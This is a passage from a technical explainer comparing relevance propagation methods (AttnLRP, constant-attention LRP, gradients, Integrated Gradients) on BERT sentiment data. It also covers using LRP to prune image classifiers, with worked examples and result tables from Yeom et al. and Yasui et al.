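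The softmax is a second source of error. AttnLRP replaces it with a linear approximation at the actual match scores. You et al. argue that this can fail when several tokens have large and similar match scores. The attention weights are then nearly equal and the local slopes are a poor guide to which token matters, although hiding one token could change the output greatly. They also argue that a softmax with equal inputs still spreads attention evenly, so LRP can distribute relevance that reflects this default instead of any evidence in the text.

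Hiding a token also changes the weights of the others. In the earlier example with values of 6 and 2 and weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the output is 5. Without the first token the output would be 2, and without the second it would be 6, so the leave-one-out scores are 3 and −1. Holding the weights constant gives scores of 4.5 and 0.5, and AttnLRP gives about 2.46 and 0.25, excluding the query's share. Both rules rank the tokens correctly, but neither shows that the second token lowers the output.

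To see how much the softmax matters in practice, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the rule by Ali and colleagues, which holds the attention weights constant. They tested both on the language model BERT, using film reviews from SST (single sentences) and IMDB (longer texts). They measured each method's correlation with leave-one-out, and also removed tokens from the most to the least relevant and in the reverse order. The gap in the table is the difference between the curves for the two orders, and a larger gap is better.

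| Method | SST correlation | SST gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Holding the attention weights constant predicts the effect of hiding a single token much better on SST, but hardly better on IMDB. The improvement comes mainly from the later layers. Holding the weights constant only in the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the SST correlation to 0.55, compared with 0.29 for only the first six. Holding the weights constant removes both the softmax rule and the halving of the product of weights and values, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two causes the error.

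How well a method does in a removal test can depend on how much the researchers remove at once, as the last row of the table shows. Leave-one-out scores by definition perfectly predict the effect of removing a single token, yet both forms of LRP order the tokens better for removing many of them. The difference is large on IMDB, perhaps partly because the ordered test removed 16 neighbouring tokens at a time. Occlusion showed the same weakness in the sensitivity-n test.

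The study doesn't test the plain gradient or gradient times input, so it ranks versions of LRP but doesn't show how they compare with the gradient. The near-zero correlations of Integrated Gradients don't show this either, because that method averages gradients along a line of inputs.

### Pruning image classifiers

Pruning permanently removes parts of a network to make it smaller. In image classifiers, these parts can be filters, which are groups of hidden units that detect the same pattern at every position of the image. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used relevance to choose which filters to remove. They applied the z⁺-rule with a starting value of 1 for the correct class, so that every reference image had equal influence, and added up each filter's relevance.

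The comparison includes the size of the gradient and a criterion based on a first-order Taylor expansion. The Taylor criterion estimates how much the training loss would change if an activation became zero, by multiplying the activation by the derivative of the loss with respect to it. It is therefore a counterpart of gradient times input for hidden units.

At (4, 1), the derivatives of the output with respect to h1, h2 and h3 are 1, 2 and 4 in size. Pruning by gradient size would therefore keep h3, although removing it changes nothing at this input. Activation times derivative gives −3, 10 and 0, which are the exact effects of removing each unit. The z⁺-rule gives all relevance to h2 and none to h1, even though removing h1 would raise the output from 7 to 10. Missing this effect may do little harm to a classifier if removing h1 only raises the score of the correct class. A single reference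 input is also a poor basis for pruning, because h3 is essential whenever x2 is larger than x1.

Yeom and colleagues removed 5% of the filters at a time and retrained the network after each step. The table shows the resulting test accuracy in percent:

| Network and images | Filters removed | Unpruned | Gradient | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.6 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
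| VGG-16, Event 8 | 55% | 96.0 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.2 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.4 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 98.0 |

Pruning with LRP preserved the most accuracy in each case, but the gradient and Taylor criteria produced faster networks. On Scene 15, VGG-16 needed 15.5 billion multiplications per image before pruning, 6.9 billion after pruning with LRP, and 4.8 billion after pruning with the gradient criterion. The gradient criterion removed more filters from the lower layers, where each filter requires more computation. Comparing networks with the same number of filters therefore favours LRP, and its lead could be smaller if the networks were compared at equal speed.

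Retraining lets a network recover from poor pruning choices, so the methods differ more without it. Yeom and colleagues pruned networks to specialise them to three random ImageNet classes, using ten reference images per class and no retraining. At the pruning levels where the gap was widest, networks pruned with LRP were more accurate than those pruned with the gradient by 28.0 percentage points on VGG-16, 63.6 on ResNet-18 and 54.5 on ResNet-50. LRP's largest leads over the Taylor criterion were 9.6, 61.8 and 51.8 points, respectively.

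One reason may be that relevance changes less when the reference images change. In small networks with 3,000 hidden units, the researchers used different random sets of reference images to select the 250 most important units under each criterion. On average, two selections shared 93–94% of their units under LRP, 64–76% under the gradient and 46–51% under the Taylor criterion. This agrees with the finding that the z⁺-rule changes smoothly where the gradient jumps. The team again included several of LRP's inventors.

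An independent group, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), observed in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs* that pruning by relevance can make accuracy collapse for one class while the others remain intact. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which less relevance flows back from the output of a class that pruning has damaged, so the filters that class needs receive low scores and are pruned next. A starting value of 1 and the z⁺-rule should weaken this effect, because every reference image then distributes the same total relevance. The explanation fits LRP-ε better, because that rule loses relevance at weakly activated units, and Yasui and colleagues describe their method with LRP-ε.

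After each step, their remedy computes the harmonic mean of the class accuracies, which drops to zero if any class fails completely. If the mean falls, the algorithm halves the number of filters to remove. Once that number reaches one, it tries up to ten candidates and deletes the one that does the least damage.

Yasui and colleagues tested relevance-based pruning with added accuracy checks on pairs of ImageNet classes, using 30 reference images per class and no retraining. Averaged over pruning levels up to 95%, VGG-16 kept an accuracy of 86.4% with this method, 74.9% with the iterative method by Yeom and colleagues, and 42.9% when filters were chosen by the size of their weights. Adding the same checks to the weight criterion raised its accuracy to 81.2%, so most of relevance's advantage over weights disappeared once the algorithm measured some of the damage directly. The experiment did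 not include a gradient criterion. The checks add computing time during pruning but do not slow the finished network.
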